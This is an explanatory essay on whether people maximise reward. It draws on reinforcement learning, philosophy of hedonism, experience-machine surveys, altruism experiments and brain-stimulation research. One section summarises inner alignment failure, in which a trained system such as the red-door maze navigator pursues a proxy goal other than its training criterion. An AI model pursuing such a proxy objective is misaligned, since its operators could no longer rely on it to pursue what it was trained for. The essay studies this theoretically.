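# Do people maximise reward, or are human values misaligned with the brain's reward circuitry?

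## What it would mean for people to maximise reward

People and other animals have innate brain systems that respond to certain events (sugar on the tongue, warmth, an injury, perhaps a friend's smile) with an internal signal of how good or bad the present moment is. Much learning depends on this signal, with actions becoming more common when they lead to a good signal and rarer when they lead to a bad one. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs improve by trial and error against a numerical score called reward, works on the same principle, and its textbooks describe such a program as learning to maximise its reward. If brains learn in a similar way, one might conclude that people are also really after the signal, whatever they say about their children, their friends or justice.

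Many people think they don't maximise reward, and they may be right. One view is that people do maximise reward, though imperfectly. The rival view is that learning by reward gave people motives aimed at other things, and that these motives no longer match what the brain's reward systems score highly. AI safety researchers took an interest in the question because the human brain is the most familiar case of a capable mind shaped by reward. The opening post of a 2022 online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, called the link between the two "highly circuitous" and asked for the best available account of the mechanism.

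### Pizza with friends

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) starts with the example of someone going out for pizza with friends after work. When they take a bite, the taste triggers reward in their brain.

The *reward signal* is that internal event, which marks the moment as good and drives learning. The *reward function* is the rule that determines how much of the signal is triggered under different conditions. For example, the same slice of pizza might trigger more on an empty stomach than on a full one. *Reward circuitry* means the innate brain systems that implement the rule and deliver the signal. The pizza itself is only a trigger for the signal under the right conditions.

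Before biting the pizza, the person thought that it would be fun to see friends and that the pizza shop was nearby, took out their wallet, and lifted the slice. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which of these thoughts and actions the reward strengthens. According to Turner, many of them get some credit and become more likely in similar situations. A thought about reward also gets credit, but only if the person had one. If they had walked to the shop thinking about how the pizza would activate their reward circuitry, the reward would strengthen that thought, and they would become slightly more likely to do things for the sake of the reward signal.

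Pizza and the reward signal normally arrive together, so watching someone eat pizza doesn't show which of them the person wanted. Turner's test is a choice between eating the pizza with no reward signal and getting the signal with no pizza. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the usual outcome over the outcome without reward. Collecting a lot of reward is not enough to meet this definition. The agent doesn't have to think explicitly about reward, because the definition concerns its choices.

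Turner expects most people to take the pleasure and skip the pizza, unless they are very hungry and need the calories. He is guessing, without survey evidence, and he does not know how pleasure relates to the quantity that drives learning in the brain, though he doubts they are the same. The guess is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people only want things in the outside world. But it does not make most people reward optimisers, because the definition requires them to choose reward reliably. Pizza is an easy case because people eat it largely for the taste. Many people would hesitate if they had to choose between their friends' company without the reward signal and the signal without the company, and a parent might readily choose a child's welfare over the signal.

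### How a sound comes to predict cheese

One bite changes little. The effect of reward over many repetitions is easier to follow in numbers, and for that one more term is necessary. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation, plan or thought leads to. The standard rule for improving the estimate, temporal-difference learning, compares what the learner expected at one moment with what it finds at the next:

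error = r + V(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(state) is the value the learner attached to the situation it was in, and V(next state) is the value of the situation it is in now. The result is the *reward prediction error*, which is positive when things turn out better than expected. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

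new V(state) = old V(state) + learning rate × error

(Textbook versions also shrink V(next state) by a discount factor, so that distant rewards count for less. The example here leaves that out.)

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates the rule with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, with r = 1. Suppose that the sound starts with a value of 0, that nothing of value follows the cheese, and that the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the sound's value rises by half of that.

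| Trial | Value of the sound before | Error when the cheese arrives | Value of the sound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

After n trials the value is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 1 without reaching it. The cheese is as rewarding on the fourth trial as on the first, but the mouse learns an eighth as much from it because by then it expects the cheese. Reward and reward prediction error are therefore different quantities, and the brain chemical dopamine appears to track something closer to the error.

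If a light now comes on before the sound, the error when the sound starts is 0 + 0.9375 − 0, and the light's value rises from 0 to about 0.47, although no cheese has directly followed it. Value spreads backwards this way from a reward to earlier and earlier signs of it, which is roughly how a friend's text message could become attractive even though it arrives hours before any pizza.

The same arithmetic can lower a value. If the cheese stops coming after the fourth trial, the next error is 0 + 0 − 0.9375, and the sound's value drops to about 0.47, then to 0.23, and so on. Similarly, a person might sincerely prefer the pizza without the signal tonight, but if every later pizza also came without it, a learner of this simple kind would gradually lose interest in pizza. So reward can sustain a preference for pizza even when the person isn't choosing pizza for the reward.

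According to de Font-Reaulx, people expect reward to play two roles, which discussions of reward tend to blur. It is supposed to be a teaching signal simple enough for innate circuitry to produce, and also what the agent is trying to get. In the standard mathematics, a single number, r, plays both roles by definition, but there may be no single thing in a person that does.

### Three claims in one sentence

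"People maximise reward" can mean that they behave as if maximising reward, that their learning system tends to increase reward, or that they want the reward signal.

The claim that people act as if they maximise reward can be nearly empty. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term "behavioural objective" for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and note that arguably even a bottle cap has one. If the cap gets 1 point for doing what it in fact does and 0 for anything else, its score is perfect. An as-if claim about people becomes more interesting when it specifies the reward in advance and then predicts choices that nobody has yet observed. Even then, it describes a pattern in behaviour that quite different mental mechanisms could produce.

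The claim about the learning system is stronger, and it is probably true of much human learning. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains it with a fanciful example in which an agent called DEDRA acts on her desires. A demon inside her head can see the reward signal and edits her desires when they don't match it. For example, if she felt 10 points of desire for some outcome and it brought −5 points of reward, the demon turns the desire down. The demon does not understand the world or what her desires mean, and works by rules of thumb, such as adjusting whatever she happens to be thinking about. DEDRA's desires correspond to the value function, and the demon to the learning rule that updates it. Byrnes concludes that DEDRA and the demon together make up a reward-maximising agent, while DEDRA herself pursues whatever she currently desires, which may or may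 not include reward.

"Maximising" is too strong a word even for the combined system. Reward can strengthen only what a learner has in some way tried or considered, so a person can settle into a life that brings much less reward than the best one available.

*Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) describes two general reasons why something might be very good at achieving an outcome. A process may have selected its behaviour for achieving that outcome, or predictions about how to achieve it may guide the behaviour. Selection explains how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, while prediction explains how a hacker gets into a secure system, and only the hacker intends the result. The two kinds of behaviour differ in unfamiliar conditions. If one route closes, the hacker looks for another, whereas selected behaviour often continues unchanged and stops working. Douglas allows that many real cases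 are mixtures, and people clearly are one. Because people plan, predictions about how to achieve some outcome guide their behaviour, and the dispute is over whether that outcome is reward.

Only the claim that people want the signal is about motives, and it comes in degrees. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, "I want a higher reward, other things equal", from a strong one, in which higher reward is all the person cares about. He suggests that nearly everyone has the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one. This assumes that wanting to feel good is the same as wanting the reward signal, which he doubts. Turner's pizza guess fits this distinction well, since a person with the weak drive would give up a slice of pizza for the signal but would not give up their friends.

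A person who wants reward above all else may pursue it imperfectly and miss much of it through ignorance or bad planning, so a life with little reward does not show that the person wanted something else more. Stronger evidence would come from someone who understands that an option would bring more of the reward signal and turns it down anyway. Even then, the person may be refusing a large reward now to get more later.

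### Natural selection, reward circuitry, learned values

Natural selection shaped the reward function by favouring genes according to their inclusive fitness, roughly how many copies of them an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives who share them. Some of those genes built reward circuitry, which helps to shape a person's *learned values* over their lifetime. These are the things the person comes to want or care about through learning, as distinct from the reward signal that helped to shape them.

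A mismatch can occur at either step. An artificial sweetener may trigger the reward signal without helping reproduction, which is a mismatch between natural selection and reward circuitry. Someone who turns down a drug, knowing that it would trigger an enormous reward signal, has a mismatch between reward circuitry and learned values. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a decision not to have children. This departs from what natural selection favours, but we cannot tell from the decision alone at which step the mismatch occurred. The reward circuitry might never have rewarded having children directly, or it might have done so and the person came to care about other things.

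Hubinger and colleagues describe a problem in machine learning called *inner alignment failure*, in which a trained system pursues something other than the criterion used to train it. They offered human evolution as an analogy, though they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They separate what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. In one of their examples, a program learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Training rewards it for reaching doors, but reaching red things would have earned the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may head competently for the red objects.

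In the evolutionary analogy, the criterion for inner alignment is genetic fitness. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes uses the same term with the reward function as the criterion, so a mind is inner-aligned when its value function's rating of a plan agrees with the reward the plan would actually bring. He warns readers about the two uses. "Human values are an inner alignment failure" could mean that people do not care about spreading their genes, which few would dispute. It could also mean that people's values diverge from what their own reward circuitry rewards, a far more contentious claim that Quintin Pope argued for in the 2022 discussion.

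Human values also agree with reward more easily in ordinary life than in thought experiments. If someone loves pizza evenings and their reward circuitry responds strongly to those evenings, their value function agrees with reward about them, even if they never think about reward. The agreement might fail for a pizza evening that produced no reward signal. A value function that matched reward on every possible plan, however strange, would rate that evening low, and a person with such a value function would pass Turner's test for a reward optimiser. How far human values are aligned with reward therefore depends on which situations count.

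A commenter in the 2022 discussion doubted that inner alignment makes sense for a brain, because the process that trains the brain has no intent or model of the world and only makes local changes to neural connections. The commenter asked what the brain would be aligned with, and whether cutting out the senses and stimulating the brain directly would count as aligned. The lack of intent seems harmless, since natural selection has none either and still supplies a criterion, but the question about direct stimulation is harder. *Wireheading* means triggering the reward signal directly instead of bringing about the conditions that normally produce it, such as getting food when hungry. A wireheader meets the criterion perfectly if it is the signal itself, but fails it badly if it is those conditions. Someone who refuses to wirehead is then misaligned with the signal, yet may be well aligned with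 the conditions.

### Whose list of values?

Like "maximise", "human values" has no settled meaning. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes first asked for a definition and offered two. Human values might be everything a person wants, desires or prefers, or they might be what the person would name if asked for their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect or with more wisdom. He thought most people mean the second, but he had heard at least a couple of alignment researchers use the first. The first definition makes the question easier, because the question is then directly about how the brain works. The second requires someone to decide how much reflection, and what kind, should count.

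The definition of "values" changes how the evidence looks. For example, a smoker may crave another cigarette despite having resolved to quit. In the broad sense, both the craving and the resolution are among the smoker's values, but in the reflective sense, probably only the resolution is. The craving fits well with the picture of a person driven by reward, much better than the resolution does. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this smoker and still give opposite answers on whether human values follow reward, if one counts cravings as values and the other counts only considered ideals.

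## Pleasure or the things that please: the argument before brain science

Long before anyone knew about reward circuitry, philosophers argued over a similar claim about pleasure. *Psychological hedonism* is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham stated it at the start of *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), writing that nature has placed people under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which determine what they will do.

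A desire is instrumental if someone has it only because they believe it will lead to something else they want, and ultimate if it doesn't depend on such a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants to go to Main Street only because they want an espresso and believe the best place to get one is there. A hedonist can therefore admit that people want espresso, money and happy children, and hold that they want all of these as means to pleasure.

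Bentham said that pleasure and pain also settle what people *ought* to do. That claim is separate from psychological hedonism, which is about motives, and a person can accept either without the other. Someone could believe that people only ever pursue their own pleasure and find this regrettable, or believe that pleasure is the only good thing and that most people foolishly pursue other things.

Psychological hedonism closely resembles the claim that people want the reward signal. However, pleasure and the reward signal may not be the same thing, so an argument against psychological hedonism counts against the claim about reward only to the extent that the two occur together.

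### Butler's stone

The English clergyman Joseph Butler attacked this kind of view in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), decades before Bentham wrote. He separated two kinds of motive. *Self-love* is a person's general desire for their own happiness, and someone acting from it wants outside things only as means to that happiness. "Particular affections", such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of a neighbour, are each a desire for some outside thing.

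Butler's argument begins with the fact that people enjoy eating food and don't enjoy swallowing stones. He thought the difference must be that people have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure of eating then depends on the appetite, so the appetite must have been there first. He concluded that the appetite is a desire for the food itself, distinct from any desire for the pleasure of eating it. He added that a person motivated only by self-love could never be happy, because happiness consists in satisfying other desires and this person would have none.

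A popular defence of the selfish view is that every action comes from self-love, because people always act on their own desires and satisfying those desires pleases them. Butler also answered this defence, replying that people would then need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates their own advantage from someone who "runs upon certain ruin" to hurt an enemy or help a friend. This reply seems right, because a hedonism that counts every possible action as selfish can't explain why people do one thing rather than another.

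The argument about food and stones is weaker. Some pleasures don't seem to need a prior desire, such as an unexpected pleasant smell or a baby's first taste of sugar. An innate reward function could explain why food pleases and stones don't. Food would trigger the reward signal, and the desire for food would develop after some experience of eating it, just as the sound gained value for the mouse only after the cheese had arrived.

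Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, described a deeper problem with Butler's argument in *Unto Others* (1998). Even if every pleasure comes from satisfying a desire for some outside thing, a hedonist can still say that people have that desire because they want pleasure. For example, a person might want food because they want pleasure and believe that eating will provide it. The desire for food then comes before the pleasure of eating, as Butler's argument requires, but it is still only a means to pleasure. Butler confused the pleasure of satisfying a desire with the desire for pleasure. Sober and Wilson also rejected hedonism, but on evolutionary grounds.

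Butler's argument is stronger for pleasures that come only to people who already care about something. A football fan enjoys a win that means nothing to the person in the next seat. If the fan wants the win only for the pleasure, and the win is pleasant only because the fan wants it, the explanation is circular, so something else must have started the fan caring.

### How money comes to matter for itself

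John Stuart Mill, who shared Bentham's view that happiness is the only ultimate aim, explained how this kind of caring could start. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he used the example of money, which people at first want only for what it buys. They come to associate it with the many satisfactions it accompanies, and some end up wanting to have it more than to spend it. That desire can grow as they lose interest in the things money buys. Mill thought people come to want power, fame and virtue for their own sake in the same way. For example, a child might at first tell the truth to avoid punishment, and later hate the thought of lying even when nobody would find out.

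This is an early theory of learned values, and it resembles temporal-difference learning. But the mouse stopped valuing the sound once the cheese stopped coming, whereas a miser goes on loving money he never spends. Having money may itself have become pleasant, so that the miser is still getting his reward, or his desire may have outlasted the pleasure that created it.

Mill chose the first explanation. He said that money had become part of the miser's happiness, so he could still maintain that people want nothing except happiness. This concedes a lot to Butler. If "part of happiness" covers anything a person wants for its own sake, then Mill agrees that people want outside things for their own sake, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about wording.

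Mill's account also makes it easy to confuse how a desire arose with what it is a desire for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosophers Piccinini and Schulz (2019) about people who learned to care about others because caring brought them rewards. These people may now want someone else's welfare for its own sake, which Piccinini and Schulz call "non-classical" altruism. They see a taint of egoism in it, since these people have the desire only because they benefited from it, but they still count it as altruism. If they are right, proving that a person learned all their kindness through reward would not prove that they are kind for the sake of reward.

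### The experience machine

Decades before Turner's pizza test, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar way to separate pleasure from the things that please people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he described a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which the person enters for life and forgets doing so. Other people can use machines too, so nobody has to stay out to help them.

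Nozick expected most people to refuse to enter the machine, and they do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the 1974 scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. Philosophers surveyed in 2020 gave similar answers, with 77% of 1,642 respondents leaning against entering and 13% leaning towards it (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*).

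Philosophers usually direct the example at the view that only pleasure makes a person's life go well for them. But it also seems to count against psychological hedonism, because most people turn down the more pleasant option. Silverstein (2000), defending hedonism, replied that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in reality. This reply has the same weakness as Mill's, since a desire can arise from the desire for pleasure and still be for something else. A more modest reply is that people refuse because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant, just as they might put off a trip to the dentist that would spare them pain later. On this view, they want pleasure but pursue it badly. This probably explains some refusals, though it is unclear how many.

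Another doubt is that people may choose reality because of *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. People who answer Nozick's question believe that they already live in reality, so choosing it also keeps the life they know. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) therefore reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their life so far inside a machine and could now unplug. Some were told nothing about their real life, some that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The students had never studied philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education.

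Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that people might choose the machine for Boris because it offered so much more pleasure, while still believing that reality matters. Rowland's own version made Boris's two possible lives equally happy.

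| Question | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Would you enter Nozick's machine? (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
| Would you leave the machine for an undescribed life? (de Brigard) | 24 | 54% |
| Would you leave it for prison? (de Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Would you leave it for Monaco? (de Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Which life is best for Boris, if the machine is far more pleasant? (Weijers) | 77 | 45% |
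| Which life is best for Boris, if both are equally happy? (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |

The 13% figure comes only from the prison version, in which reality is awful. The other two groups split about evenly. Some sources, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cite the 13% alone, as though it were the general result of reversing the question. With 24 students in each group, small differences between the percentages mean little. Weijers also notes that de Brigard did not ask his own students Nozick's original question, so it is hard to say how much of the drop from 84% is due to the reversal.

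In the Monaco case, leaving the machine would have given the students reality and, presumably, a more pleasant life, yet half of them chose to stay. This supports de Brigard's point that people may refuse Nozick's machine because they are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. But it gives psychological hedonism little support. Someone who turns down a more pleasant life because they are used to this one isn't choosing the most pleasure, unless they expect the change itself to be very distressing or doubt that the new life will be as good as promised. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (de Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations.

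They may also be thinking of the people they would leave behind. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked 140 American adults online whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences, and 42% said yes. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68% said yes. Concern for family and friends seems to explain much of people's reluctance to enter the machine.

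These surveys tell people to ignore their concern for others, because it would distort a study of well-being. Some people bring it up anyway, with answers such as "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as a possible failure to accept the terms of the story, but they are evidence about what motivates people. A person who can't set aside their husband and son, even while answering a questionnaire, doesn't sound like someone who wants only pleasure. Still, the evidence is weak, because people can be wrong about why they chose something and refusing an imaginary machine has no consequences.

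People's answers also depend on whether they would stay in contact with the world. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel more pleasant without changing how the world looks, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is closer than the machine to a pure offer of the reward signal, since it lets people keep their friends and work, but about half still turned it down.

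Rowland's survey comes closest to separating reality from pleasure. It did not let people answer that Boris's two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a severe flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and that indifferent people would have split about evenly. This seems fair, but when both lives are equally happy, even a faint preference for reality can decide the choice, so the result doesn't show how much pleasure people would give up for reality. Another limit is that Rowland asked what would be best for Boris, and people do not always want what they judge to be best.

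### Would you take Elaine's place?

The old hedonist explanation of helping is that other people's suffering upsets us, so we help to feel better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retell a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who gave money to a beggar and explained that the gift relieved his own distress as well as the beggar's. But if Hobbes wanted only relief, and could have got it for less money by walking away, he should have walked away. Laboratory experiments on helping put people in situations where their choice seemed to involve a real sacrifice.

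The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues built on this idea in 1981. Students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. In fact, Elaine was working with the experimenters and the video was a recording. After the second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the watching student whether they would take her place.

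Students in the easy-escape groups could leave immediately if they said no. Those in the difficult-escape groups would have to watch eight more trials. The experimenters also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students, her values and interests closely matched their own, which earlier research suggested would increase their empathy for her. For the rest, her answers were very different from theirs. Each of the four groups had 11 students, and these percentages offered to take the shocks:

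| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

Most of the low-empathy students left when they could, as Hobbes's explanation predicts, but most of the high-empathy students stayed to help even when they were free to go. The groups were small, but Batson and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments with a different way of making escape easy or difficult and a different kind of need.

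They broke the pattern in one study by telling students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt strong empathy then tended to leave if escape was easy. A person can sincerely want to help someone and want even more to avoid severe pain, so this doesn't show that the students' concern was selfish.

Critics of the experiments replied that leaving the room may not end the distress. A student who feels little for Elaine can expect to forget her, while one who feels a lot may expect the memory to trouble them for days. The high-empathy students might then have helped because helping was the only way to relieve their own feelings. This is plausible, at least for people we love, since we wouldn't expect to stop worrying about our mother's suffering by walking out of the room.

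Another egoistic explanation is that people help because they fear disapproval, and expect more of it when they feel empathy for the person in need. Batson's group tested this in 1986 with notes from a lonely first-year student, Janet, who was hoping to find a friend. Some participants tried to imagine how Janet felt as they read the notes, and others concentrated on how she got her message across. They could then volunteer to spend time with her. For some, nobody would know if they declined, while for others, Janet and the experimenter would know. Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others whether or not anyone would find out, so fear of disapproval does not explain the effect of empathy.

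They may still have expected to feel guilty if they refused or pleased with themselves if they agreed, and secrecy removes neither feeling. In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that the general method is to arrange a situation in which helping is no longer the best way to reach some selfish goal, and see whether people still help. This can rule out one selfish goal at a time. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argued for a mixture of motives, some of them truly altruistic. The experiments make the simplest hedonist explanations of helping look unlikely, but a hedonist can still appeal to private feelings that the helper expects to have later. A better test would be to offer the student a pill that took away all their distress and guilt about Elaine, while she went on getting the shocks.

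## When reward can be triggered directly: brain stimulation and drugs since 1954

Since the 1950s, researchers have passed electric current into the brains of animals and a few people, which is a little like connecting them to Nozick's imaginary machine. An animal that presses a lever and gets only current seems to be working for the reward signal itself. Addictive drugs also act on reward circuitry without the events that normally set it off. These cases are the strongest direct evidence that animals and people maximise reward.

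### Rats at the lever

James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University found the effect by accident. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, they were studying the brain systems that control sleep when one rat kept returning to the part of its cage where it had received a pulse of current. For the experiment they published in 1954, they implanted electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on the current. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted the intervals in which the rat responded at least once. These are some of the results:

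| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current available | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Medial geniculate body | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

Current to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain, had by far the most consistent effect. Olds and Milner called its control over the animals "extreme" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*) and thought it might exceed that of any reward used on animals before. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate body avoided the lever when it delivered current, so current there was probably unpleasant. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the other figures are rough. The septal rats pressed the lever much less once the current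 stopped, like the mouse that lost interest in the sound when the cheese stopped coming.

Many psychologists at the time thought that reward was only the relief of a drive such as hunger, so animals acted to escape discomfort and not to seek pleasure. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) argued that rats working to stimulate their own brains did not fit this theory, and that the older hedonist view, in which animals both seek pleasure and avoid pain, fitted better. At the most effective sites, rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

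To test whether the pressing was only a compulsion produced by the small box, Olds had rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four, so they had learned where to go and went there without needing to be stimulated first. In another test, rats had to cross a floor that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation put up with far more painful shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without eating.

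Those comparisons used separate groups of rats, and no rat had to give up food for the current. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) made rats choose between the two by giving them one hour a day to press one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. Such a rat comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. Monkeys may be similar. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) reports an unpublished story about a macaque that gripped its control so hard that a mechanic had to pull it away with a motor from an aircraft's landing gear.

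This extreme behaviour depends on where the electrode is. Olds found that rats with electrodes in the forebrain could become sated. One of them pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or the whole 24. At some sites rats pressed more when they were hungry, and at others when they had more male sex hormone. Olds concluded that there were separate reward systems for food, sex and so on. If he was right, an electrode delivers only part of what reward circuitry normally provides, and "the reward signal" may refer to several signals.

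### Robert Heath's patients

People, unlike rats, can describe what the stimulation feels like. The psychiatrist Robert Heath led most of the early human work at Tulane University in New Orleans. The programme began in 1950 as a treatment for schizophrenia and involved about 100 patients over three decades, according to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000).

The best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Heath gave him a device with buttons that stimulated different parts of his brain, and he soon pressed mainly the one for the septal area. He pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session and 1,500 times on another occasion. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that the man felt pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and that he "protested each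 time the unit was taken from him".

Heath was trying to make B-19, a gay man, heterosexual, as the article's title suggests. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so it is doubtful that he agreed freely. Heath later hired a prostitute to have sex with B-19 and stimulated B-19's brain during the encounter. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". Baumeister notes that the press and other doctors mostly praised the Tulane programme for almost 20 years, until sharp public criticism began in the early 1970s.

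The ethics paper *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes another Tulane experiment, from 1963, as a clear case of mind control. A 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures and could operate them with a lever and a button. The researchers kept changing which electrode each control activated, to see whether they could steer his behaviour as others had done with rats, dogs and dolphins.

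These abuses matter for the evidence as well as for ethics, because a patient who depends on his doctor, or who is in custody, may say what the doctor hopes to hear. Counts of presses are harder to distort than reports of pleasure, and not even all of Heath's reports describe pleasure. In the abstract of *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a study of two patients, he concluded that people will stimulate some regions very often "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

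HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks. The button he pressed most stimulated the septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. Heath reported in 1964 that septal stimulation had sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees without bringing any of them to orgasm. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* mentions a continuing disagreement about whether such stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation.

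### A patient who wanted the stimulator taken away

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She soon noticed that the current also gave her erotic sensations. She ran the stimulator continuously at 75% of its maximum strength and added short bursts at full strength. Like Heath's patients, she did not reach orgasm. She continued through several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat (Gizmodo, *The curious case of a woman addicted to her brain implant*).

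At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her own hygiene, and developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Over two years she suffered attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but she always demanded it back soon after, according to the extract in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

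This case is better evidence than Heath's because her doctors were not trying to produce the behaviour. It shows that a person can give up nearly everything else for something close to direct reward. But she also wanted to stop, at least some of the time. Whether she looks like a reward optimiser depends on which of her wishes we count, as with the smoker who has resolved to quit. We can't tell from one patient how common this reaction is, and well-known case reports cover only a small minority of people with electrodes in their brains.

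### "Wanting" without "liking"

Psychologist Kent Berridge proposes that someone can chase a thing so hard and enjoy it so little because *liking*, the pleasure of a reward, is separate from *wanting*, a pull towards the reward or the sights and sounds that predict it. He calls this pull "incentive salience". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge puts this "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from considered desire, such as wanting to finish a degree. The pull usually adds urgency to considered desires, but it can go against them.

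The distinction came from an unexpected result. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure, so Berridge and his colleagues expected rats without dopamine to stop enjoying sugar. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar faces, so the researchers could measure a rat's pleasure without relying on how hard it worked. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never chose to eat or drink, but they licked their lips as usual when someone put sugar solution in their mouths. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without making them enjoy it more.

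In studies of people too, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much participants wanted rewards but not how much they liked them, according to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024). Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

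In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too weak to feel or to affect the heart measurably. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Berridge also describes thirsty volunteers who were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered more money for it, though their reported mood had not changed.

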